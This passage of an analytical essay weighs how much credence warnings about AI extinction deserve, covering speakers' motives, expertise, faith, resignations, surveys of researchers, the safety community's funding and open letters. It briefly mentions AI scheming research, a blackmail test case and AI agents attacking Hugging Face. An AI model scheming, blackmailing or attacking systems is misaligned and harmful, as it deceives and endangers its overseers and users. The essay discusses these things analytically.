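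If this is true, their warnings are weaker evidence, because people who are willing to lie are more likely to warn when there is no danger. But the theory explains exaggeration better than invention. Someone who lies to save the world presumably thinks it needs saving, so they might say the risk is 10% when they believe it is 2%, but they would have less reason to invent a danger. Stock could answer that some people want money and power first and find the justification later.

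Stock mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, who gives the charge some force. He was a cryptocurrency executive who committed an enormous fraud, and he had donated to the movement and invested early in Anthropic. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, condemned the fraud and denied that good ends justify such means. His condemnation is weak evidence against the charge, since a dishonest movement would have condemned the fraud too. Private messages in which safety researchers gave much lower estimates of the risk than they gave in public would be far better evidence for Stock's view than Bankman-Fried's fraud is.

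Membership in the movement matters more clearly when counting how many people independently support a warning. People who share friends, funders and reading lists will often agree for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so agreement among ten effective altruists is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. But membership can't explain all the agreement. Altman responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, even though he has called the movement "incredibly flawed" and board members with ties to it removed him from OpenAI for a few days in 2023. He also has commercial reasons, so his support is not neutral either.

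### Profession

Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, told Gina Christian that those closest to the technology know best what it can do and that others should respect their judgement.

Green is right about what AI systems can do, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments would respond, whether power stations and laboratories have good defences, and how quickly people would notice a problem. Coxon's work on pretraining gave him no special knowledge of these things. Hubinger was much better placed to know whether Anthropic had a plan than to know the chance that everyone will die, so his statement about the plan deserves more trust than his statement about extinction.

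Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, made a similar point against AI researchers who dismiss the danger, arguing that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits, even though both subjects concern buildings. The comparison applies equally to AI researchers who are alarmed. It also raises a difficulty for Goldman's third test, because a novice has to know something about AI safety to tell which credentials are relevant.

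Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. An AI researcher may know far more than a novice about neural networks and still give too much weight to a vivid story or a friend's opinion.

Geoffrey Hinton's career shows how hard it can be to weigh a warning by the speaker's track record. He worked on neural networks for decades while most of his colleagues thought they had little future, and he was right about their potential. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. He seems to be a good judge of what neural networks can eventually learn, but less reliable about how soon this will change the world. A warning that AI may take control within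 a few years depends on both kinds of judgment.

### Faith

Goldman describes a man who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A listener can ask how any speaker, religious or not, could have found out what they are reporting.

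Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor, might well have preached the same sermon on Revelation about a harmless technology that frightened his congregation. His warning therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. This doesn't mean he is dishonest, and an atheist novelist who had always written about robot uprisings would be no better a witness.

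Religious belief can also make a reassurance uninformative. When Dan Wells wrote for CARE that history will not end through AI, he relied on God's promises, which he would have believed whatever safety tests had found. By the same reasoning, a warning of extinction would be unusually strong evidence if it came from a Christian engineer who had expected God to prevent extinction, because she would first have had to change her mind about something important.

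Pope Leo does not run experiments on AI systems. When he repeats what researchers have told him about losing control of AI, he adds little to their evidence unless he or his advisers have looked hard for flaws in it. But he offers his teaching on human dignity as a moral argument, which readers can judge on its merits without relying on him for facts about what computers can do.

A speaker's faith is also a poor guide to what they will say. Merrifield, Moore and Green are all Christians who responded to the same company warnings that September. Merrifield was suspicious, Moore thought the executives might be telling the truth, and Green wanted people to respect their judgement.

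### Leaving at a cost

At 27, Coxon gave up a career in one of the world's best-paid industries, where Karpf had noticed Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Few people would give up such a career over a danger they did not believe in, so the resignation is strong evidence that Coxon was sincere.

People can sincerely believe a warning that is false. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping left their jobs and spent their savings because he had told them that the Rapture would come on 21 May. Coxon was better placed to judge his own warning because he had spent three years inside the companies he was describing, whereas Camping's followers had no way of finding out the date.

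Some of what Coxon reported was well within his knowledge. According to Overton (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, he said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He worked beside those people for three years, so he is a good witness to what they believe, which is a separate matter from whether the belief is true. Hubinger confirmed the main point but gave a longer period, the next ten years.

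A single resignation from a large company is also weaker evidence than it feels, because the public hears about whoever happens to resign. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of resigning with a public warning if there is no danger and a 0.3% chance if there is. For an employee whom a listener picked in advance, the likelihood ratio is 3. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 resigns with a warning is about 63% without the danger and 95% with it, a ratio of only 1.5. Several independent resignations would be much stronger evidence.

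Hinton left Google in May 2023, when he was 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect the company. He gave up less by leaving than Coxon did, because he was near the end of his career and could afford to stop. His warning is more credible than the resignation alone would make it, because he said that Google had acted very responsibly, so he was not acting on a grudge, and because he was abandoning his earlier view that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He also told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He was already famous, which weakens the suspicion that he called his invention dangerous to make himself sound important.

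People who stay at a company can also make statements against their own interest. Hubinger kept his job and said publicly that his employer was not clearly on track to solve its central safety problem. Courts often give more weight to statements that damage the speaker, for the same reason that the reluctant speaker's warning raised the estimate from 10% to 40%.

### The interests of sceptics

The same rule applies to people who say there is little to fear. An investor might have a 90% chance of reassuring the public if there were no danger, and a 70% chance if there were. For a reader who starts with a 10% estimate of the danger, that investor's reassurance lowers the estimate only to about 8%. Reassurance from a sceptic whose chances are 60% if there were no danger and 10% if there were lowers it to below 2%. As with warnings, a motive to reassure makes the reassurance weaker evidence,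 but it doesn't make the danger more likely.

Yampolskiy argues that many sceptics have a motive to dismiss AI risk. The salaries, stock options and reputations of AI researchers and executives may depend on AI development continuing unobstructed, and they have reason to fear that admitting a risk would bring regulation or a ban. He compares them to tobacco companies that told the public cigarettes were safe. He also suggests that some people resist the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth.

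Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, also has an interest, because his field attracts more money when people are worried. His comparison with tobacco depends on the danger being as well established as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Yet he concedes that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing systems, because nobody can yet test a superintelligent system. Calling sceptics "deniers" because of that comparison is no fairer than calling safety researchers a cult.

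Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and strict rules could reduce the value of those investments, so he has a financial reason to describe the worriers as Baptists and bootleggers. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and so does Yudkowsky. Academic critics who have built a reputation on exposing hype would be embarrassed to say that the hype was true, as a safety researcher would be to say that the danger was imaginary.

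A listener who discounts Amodei because Anthropic is selling shares should therefore discount Andreessen too. This sets aside both men's testimony but does not refute their arguments. In the 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that AI will never want to kill anyone because it is not alive. Readers can reject that argument without knowing what he owns, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not alive.

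## Who makes up the AI safety community, and which researchers worry

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research and 500 did other work. These figures cover people at organisations that focus on safety, so they leave out many who study it elsewhere.

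Far more people do other kinds of AI research than work on AI safety. They are less worried on average than safety researchers, and a survey of one group's opinions is weak evidence of the other's.

### Ahmed's study of the community

The fullest description of the community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. The five worked together at Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre. According to the centre, Ahmed had earlier done field research on China's social credit system.

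Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term in the early 1990s to explain how experts influence governments. His cases included the experts who warned about the ozone layer, so the term is not in itself a criticism.

Ahmed and colleagues used an ethnographic approach to study how members of the AI safety community build and maintain it through their social, intellectual and organisational habits. They looked at four "sites" where ideas about AI risk develop and spread. They did not count the members or test their forecasts.

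The first site is career advice and online forums, which Ahmed and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and starts following forum debates. Hoping to do the most good, the student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make such models safer. Eventually the student notices that one community has influenced their friendships, their career and much of what politicians and journalists say about AI.

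Members of the AI safety community forecast when human-level AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is, and these estimates affect what they do next. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years will choose quicker projects than someone who expects it in thirty.

The other two sites are research papers and prize competitions. Prizes let a funder attract newcomers to questions it considers important. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about AI. Such a contest invites disagreement, but the funder still sets the question and chooses the winners.

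Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas keep reaching people outside it. The community grew faster with Bankman-Fried's money and survived the collapse of his business.

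Ahmed and colleagues explain convincingly how the ideas spread. Their account is less useful for deciding whether AI safety is unusual, because they did not examine other communities in depth. Cancer researchers also have career advisers, conferences, grants and prizes that reinforce one another. A comparison with the AI ethics community would have shown which habits are unique to safety research.

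The paper also appeared in a special issue with a critical purpose. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Ahmed has since become more openly critical. The notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarise her view that the community is sustained by a "spiral of reproduced urgency" and that much of it is rooted in American hostility to China. Rivalry with China helps explain why companies hurry, but it does not explain well why researchers fear losing control of AI. Some of those researchers, such as the AI Futures Project, want an agreement with China.

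### Replies from inside the community

Few members seem to have responded to the paper directly. When someone shared it on LessWrong, one reader complained that the abstract was hard to read and its main point hard to find.

Interviews with 17 AI safety experts, published as *Big Picture AI Safety*, are more informative about what insiders think. They took place between March 2023 and February 2024, before the paper came out. When asked what mistakes the community had made, the experts independently raised part of Ahmed's criticism. Common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theory, and putting people off with extreme views. Some also regretted the community's support for leading AI companies.

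The 17 interviewees also disagreed with each other more than the interviewer had expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. This is some evidence against the idea of a single coherent community, although all of them took existential risk from AI at least fairly seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several interviewees criticised, was available to take part.

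### Growth since the study

The community that Ahmed and colleagues described is now a smaller part of the field. In an online tracker of AI safety papers, organisations and funders devoted to safety had supported five of the nine papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 from 2026, or about 16%. The dedicated groups publish more every year, but outsiders' output has grown faster.

Universities have also become more interested in AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor, told the news site Transformer that most academics used to regard work on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the old suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

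Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, roughly double the number who worked full time in the field in 2025. Many of these fellows will presumably end up in jobs outside the field.

### Religion, age and education

The best-known data on the AI safety community come from surveys of effective altruists and rationalists. The survey of effective altruists had 2,078 respondents in 2024, and an unofficial LessWrong survey had 279 that year. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares American adults with readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists.

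| | Effective altruists, 2024 | LessWrong users, 2024 | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69% | 81% | 88% | 45% |
| Average age | 32 | 32 | 38 | 50 |
| Atheist, agnostic or non-religious | 80% (in 2022) | 89% | 77% | 27% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | – | 70% | 88% | 36% |

The survey of effective altruists last included a question about religion in 2022, when 3,567 people took part. Sleegers and Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that the non-religious share had not changed significantly since 2019. The 2024 survey covered universities instead of degrees, and about 30% of respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. In *EA Survey 2024*, most respondents were between 20 and 40, and three-quarters were white. Politically, 70% leaned left and fewer than 5% leaned right.

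About half of the LessWrong respondents were American, while Britain and Canada accounted for about 7% each. The United States also had the most respondents in the 2022 survey of effective altruists, followed by Britain.

These figures broadly support AI ethics researchers' description of the safety community as mostly white, male, secular and highly educated. But everyone in these surveys chose to answer, and nobody knows the true composition of either movement. The organisers of the effective altruism survey suspect that less committed members are less likely to respond. LessWrong's survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016, eleven times as many as in 2024. The comparison with American adults is also rough, since an AI system wrote much of its code and its author told readers to be "appropriately suspicious".

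More basically, these are not surveys of people who work on AI safety. Only 15% of the LessWrong respondents worked in or studied AI. Not all rationalists are alarmed about AI, either. Among Astral Codex Ten readers, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, while 35% were not very or not at all worried.

The LessWrong survey also found that about 63% of respondents grew up in families that believed in God, but only 9% described themselves as theists. That fits Émile Torres's suggestion that such ideas fill the gap left by a lost faith. It fits equally well with the idea that people who question what their parents taught them enjoy a forum devoted to questioning things. Comparing how much former believers and people raised as atheists worry about AI could help decide between these explanations. If former believers did not worry more, the theory of a substitute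 religion would be much less convincing.

### Funding

Government agencies have paid for little research on alignment, so most independent groups depend on donors who already worry about advanced AI. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Transformer reported that it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and researchers preparing for AI that could transform society. Researchers in the online tracker thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers. They thanked the next most frequent philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

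Transformer's criticism of the arrangement goes against its own interest, because Coefficient Giving is also the site's main funder.

A dominant donor can influence a field without telling anybody what to conclude. If it likes one kind of research, students will learn that kind and supervisors will offer it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. He called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His complaint is about priorities within his own field, and it does not show that donors invented the danger.

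AI companies also fund a great deal of safety research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. Another former employee, a researcher, said that claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. On this evidence, companies are more likely to suppress worrying results in the research they fund than to encourage them.

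### The criticism that the field is insular

The people who fund, conduct and judge AI safety research often know one another well. The evaluation group METR began as a project of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. Many researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners at the companies whose models they study.

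Close ties help researchers collaborate quickly, but also make it easy to mistake a shared opinion for a well-tested one. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three main reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Some critics quoted by Transformer think a tight-knit group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI could over-interpret a model's behaviour. They compare research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and saw it in ambiguous gestures. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace concluded from recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously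 and want better experiments.

Evidence on how often outsiders check the work is limited. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their own limitations properly. This suggests that these researchers are candid about possible mistakes but seldom get anyone else to look for them. However, Navaie classified the papers alone, and with so few, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

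Researchers have good reasons for publishing quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the newest models have changed. Peer review in computer science also works badly, partly because overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Posting a paper online immediately lets anybody criticise it. But outside critics have to be willing to read it, and Krueger has warned that some established academics consider LessWrong's users confident and ignorant.

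The AI safety community's insularity is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts of AI takeover than to doubt test results such as the blackmail case, which other laboratories can try to repeat.

### What AI researchers in general think

The press mostly quotes prominent researchers. In September 2026, for example, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Surveys are a better guide to how common such views are.

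More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey reported in November 2026 wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took this as a sign that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners. Like the AI employees' statement in September, the result shows support for a slower pace but does not measure how large researchers think the danger is.

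The largest survey to ask for probabilities is older. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, questioned 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those it contacted replied. It gave different versions of the extinction question to different respondents, which turned out to matter:

- Asked about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
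- Asked about the same outcome within 100 years, they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.
- Asked about people being unable to control advanced AI and this causing the same outcome, they gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). These results suggest that many AI researchers took extinction seriously in 2023, but half of those who answered the first version of the question thought its chance was 5% or less.

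The higher median for loss of control is odd, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI of any kind. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording can have far larger effects. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5% when they replied with a percentage but about 750,000 times smaller when they replied with odds of "1 in" some number. That question covered extinction from any cause, but the gap is a reason not to treat the researchers' 5% as a measurement.

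A low response rate could also distort the result. Suppose a survey goes to 10,000 researchers, of whom 2,000 are worried. If 30% of the worried researchers reply but only 11.25% of the others do, the survey gets replies from 600 worried researchers and 900 others. The overall response rate is 15%, as in the AI Impacts survey, and 40% of respondents are worried although only 20% of researchers are. A survey could equally understate the share who are worried, if worried researchers were too busy or too discouraged to reply.

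Researchers in different regions have disagreed about how soon powerful AI will arrive. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Asian respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while North Americans expected it to take 74. Someone can expect powerful AI soon and also expect it to be safe, so the difference doesn't show that Asian researchers were more worried.

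All these answers are old for such a fast-moving subject. AI agents had barely begun to do useful work in 2023. The respondents might well give higher numbers after the attack on Hugging Face, or lower ones if they are impressed by how well companies handle their models.

### Familiarity with the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", differ so much. He asked about their views and their knowledge of ideas from safety research. The experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control.

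Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard argument that resources help with almost any goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

Severin Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. If he is right, many researchers dismiss arguments for AI risk that they have never heard, and their low estimates deserve less weight. The 2023 figures from AI Impacts would then understate how much risk well-informed researchers see.

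But people also avoid subjects they consider silly. Most astronomers could not define the terms of astrology, and teaching them the terms would not make them believe in it. Researchers who decided early that AI takeover was science fiction would have had little reason to learn its vocabulary. The comparison is a little unfair to safety research, because instrumental convergence is a short argument that an AI expert can assess in a few minutes. Even so, a survey taken at one time can't show whether learning the argument changed anyone's mind.

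He also asked when people should build AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the four possible answers, which ranged from never to as fast as possible and included "Eventually, but not soon". This is a better question than whether to slow down, because it separates people who want a delay from those who want a permanent ban.

### Whether worry comes before the work

People close to the safety community give much higher estimates of existential risk from AI than AI researchers in general or forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adds estimates from an audience at Harvard, who answered the question below before the event began. The Metaculus figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

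| Group | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| People at a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 (59 answers) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |
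| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause | – | 5% |

Some of the gaps come from differences in the questions. The Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. Metaculus forecasters were estimating a narrower outcome, since people could lose power permanently without dying out, and they attributed only about 3 of their 5 percentage points to AI. Much of the rest probably comes from who attended, since people who think AI might kill them are more likely to go to an evening event about it.

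The same thing can happen with careers. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 are very worried. If one in ten of the worried researchers and one in a thousand of the others move into safety work, the safety field gains 100 very worried people and 9 others. About 92% of the newcomers are very worried, compared with 10% of the whole group, though nobody has changed their mind.

Working in the field could also make people worried. If the 109 newcomers had joined at random, only about 11 would have been very worried at first. The very worried share could still rise to 92% after months of reading the same forums and having lunch with alarmed colleagues, or after months of studying good evidence that outsiders had not seen.

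Many leading safety researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. About 22% of the LessWrong respondents had found the forum through the same story. The researchers' accounts suggest that they were already worried when they took the job, partly because the community had persuaded them.

Selection affects other AI researchers as well. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to take a job making it more capable, and Jacob Coxon gave up such a job. The researchers who remain will therefore tend to be less worried than the whole group that once considered the career. Their average opinion is no more neutral than that of safety workers, though it draws on a much larger and more varied group.

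The new fellowships offer a way to separate these explanations. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so they reject many people who are almost identical to those they accept. An organiser could ask all applicants to estimate the risk before the course and again two years later. If the fellows' estimates rose and those of the narrowly rejected applicants did not, the field would be producing some of the worry. The organiser could then try to find out whether evidence or the people around them had persuaded the fellows, perhaps by asking which results had changed their minds and checking whether those results had held up.

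## Joint letters and alliances between religious and secular groups

Open letters get far more attention than surveys of researchers. They are short texts signed by well-known people, and since 2023 the signatories have included pastors and politicians as well as AI scientists. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from advanced AI, organised several of the best-known letters. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark.

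### How an open letter gathers names

The organiser usually writes the text and privately asks prominent people to sign before publication. Their names attract news coverage, and the public can then sign through an online form. These signatures need to be checked. In the first days of the 2023 pause letter, pranksters added false names, including that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

A signature shows that someone was willing to support a text publicly, though they may disagree with parts of it. Readers also can't tell how many people declined to sign. A list of 100 professors would look the same whether the organiser had asked 120 or 5,000, so it can't replace a survey as a measure of what a profession thinks.

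### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It had contacted hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks earlier. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), who were taking a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories.

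Almost none of these signatories had expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, military uses and people's attachment to chatbots. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that civil engineers would never test a new kind of bridge by letting the public use it.

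The signatories signed the letter mainly to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Many signatories did not blame the developers, who they thought were caught in a race that no company could safely leave on its own. Tegmark blamed the race on Moloch, a god to whom parents in the Bible sacrifice their children. He was borrowing from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch stands for destructive social pressures, so his point about competition does not depend on belief in the supernatural.

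Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted replied, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The interviews can't establish what most signatories believed, but they do show that some signed without expecting a catastrophe. All the respondents agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, so a signature was better evidence of that opinion than of a belief that AI would cause extinction.

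Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The sentence made only one claim, so people could hardly sign it while disagreeing with most of it. But it gave no cause and no specific remedy, so executives could sign it and continue building more powerful systems. Signatories of a longer letter commit to more on paper, but readers are less sure which parts they meant.

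### The October 2025 statement, by type of signatory

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely and controllably. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and that evening the institute reported more than 15,000 signatures.

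The table groups some of the signatories whom the institute's Hardin (2026) names in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, and adds what each group is well placed to judge.

| Type | Examples | What they can judge well |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Whether anyone knows how to control such a system |
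| Religious leaders | Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, both evangelicals; Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the pope on AI | What their traditions teach and their members might accept |
| Political figures | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Mary Robinson | Whether a ban could win political support |
| Military leaders | Mike Mullen, a retired US admiral | How rival states might respond |
| Business founders | Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak | How companies react to rules |
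| Entertainers and royalty | Stephen Fry, will.i.am, Prince Harry and Meghan | Nothing specific to AI, but they attract publicity |

Bannon was a strategist for Donald Trump, and Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser. They share few political aims, so party loyalty can't explain both signatures. Neither has tested an AI system, and both presumably relied on what researchers had told them. Their agreement is good evidence that a ban appeals to people in both parties, but it adds little to the evidence that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The same is true of the clergy's signatures. The other condition for lifting the ban is public support, and politicians and religious leaders have as much standing on that as computer scientists.

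The signatories described the proposal differently. The institute called it a prohibition, while Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The heads of the three AI companies who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this one, whose proposal would have restricted their work.

In the remarks that Hardin published, the evangelicals did not rely on religious premises. Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, warned against rushing to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. This secular framing made it easier for Fry, a well-known atheist, to sign the same text.

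### The evangelical letter to President Trump

Much of Moore's October wording had already appeared in *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), a letter to Trump that he and Samuel Rodriguez, the president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, published on 21 May. Moore, who founded a public relations firm, served on Trump's evangelical board during the first presidential campaign, and Rodriguez spoke at the 2017 inauguration.

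The signatories opened the letter by praising Trump, calling him "the AI President" and saying they believed he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence to also guide AI". They supported technology and economic growth, and wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not slow down. They also insisted that America had to win the AI race and that there was "no alternative".

They then warned against seeking victory regardless of the consequences. They favoured powerful tools for medicine and everyday problems but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They cited Elon Musk's warnings, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment and a remark by Sam Altman about AI ending the world. They asked Trump to set up an advisory council, or assign its role to an existing body, and to include religious believers and ethicists whose main concern was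 not commercial.

Near the end, they told Trump that God had positioned him for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which the Jewish wife of a Persian king learns of a plot to kill her people. Her cousin Mordecai suggests she may have become queen to save them, and warns that if she stays silent, help will come from elsewhere and she will die. A reader who knows the story could take the phrase as a demand to act as well as a compliment.

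Some Christians cite providence as a reason to stay calm about extinction, but Moore and Rodriguez used it to argue that Trump had a duty to act. That argument works only on someone who accepts that God put Trump in office, but their objection to uncontrollable machines doesn't depend on that belief.

The harder problem is combining the demands. A country that must win the race while refusing to build uncontrollable superintelligence needs some way to stop a rival from building it first. It could seek an agreement with China, or it could define winning in terms of useful, limited tools. The signatories proposed neither an agreement nor a definition of winning.

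The press first reported the letter as the work of two men, but others could sign it online, and the published list later reached 32 names. The most important addition is Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Four other signatories hold posts in Rodriguez's organisation, and the rest include a retired Church of England vicar, a Latter-day Saint and a man who describes himself only as a Christian and father. The list is evidence that some influential evangelicals were willing to support the warning, but not of how evangelicals in general felt.

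Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that the Future of Life Institute hosts the letter on its website and that its representatives shared it with journalists. The launch was at a conference in Washington, where Tegmark and Moore spoke on a panel moderated by Will Jones, the institute's head of religious work. These facts don't prove that the institute wrote the letter or that Moore and Rodriguez were insincere.

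Perrigo reported that the White House AI team was full of advisers who dismissed the risk of AI escaping control, so a secular safety group could hope that Trump would listen to friendly pastors instead. The pastors, in turn, got publicity, support from people who knew the technology, and a chance to win believers a formal role in AI policy.

### Churches and the fight over state laws

Around the same time, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. Their proposal, part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would also have tied broadband funding to states' compliance. The National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith leaders in a letter asking Congress to drop it. The association argued that the measure would concentrate power in a few hands and prevent lawmakers from protecting children, families and workers.

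In June several committee chairmen of the US Catholic bishops' conference sent Congress their own *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), which asked for a regulatory framework. In July the Senate removed the restriction on states by 99 votes to 1. State governors, child-safety groups and many others had also opposed the restriction, so it is unknown how many votes the churches changed.

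Secular campaigners and churches were allies on this issue without having to adopt each other's opinions about superintelligence. The campaigners gained partners whom conservative politicians found hard to dismiss as enemies of business or religion. The churches kept open the possibility of state laws on matters they cared about, such as children's use of chatbots.

Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, offers a reason why religious conservatives were willing to oppose their own party's leaders. He argues that technology executives and social conservatives, who had united behind Trump, hold rival ideas of what a human being is. They could ignore this difference in many disputes, but not in the push to speed up AI, and the partnership collapsed within about a year.

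### The Future of Life Institute's religious programme

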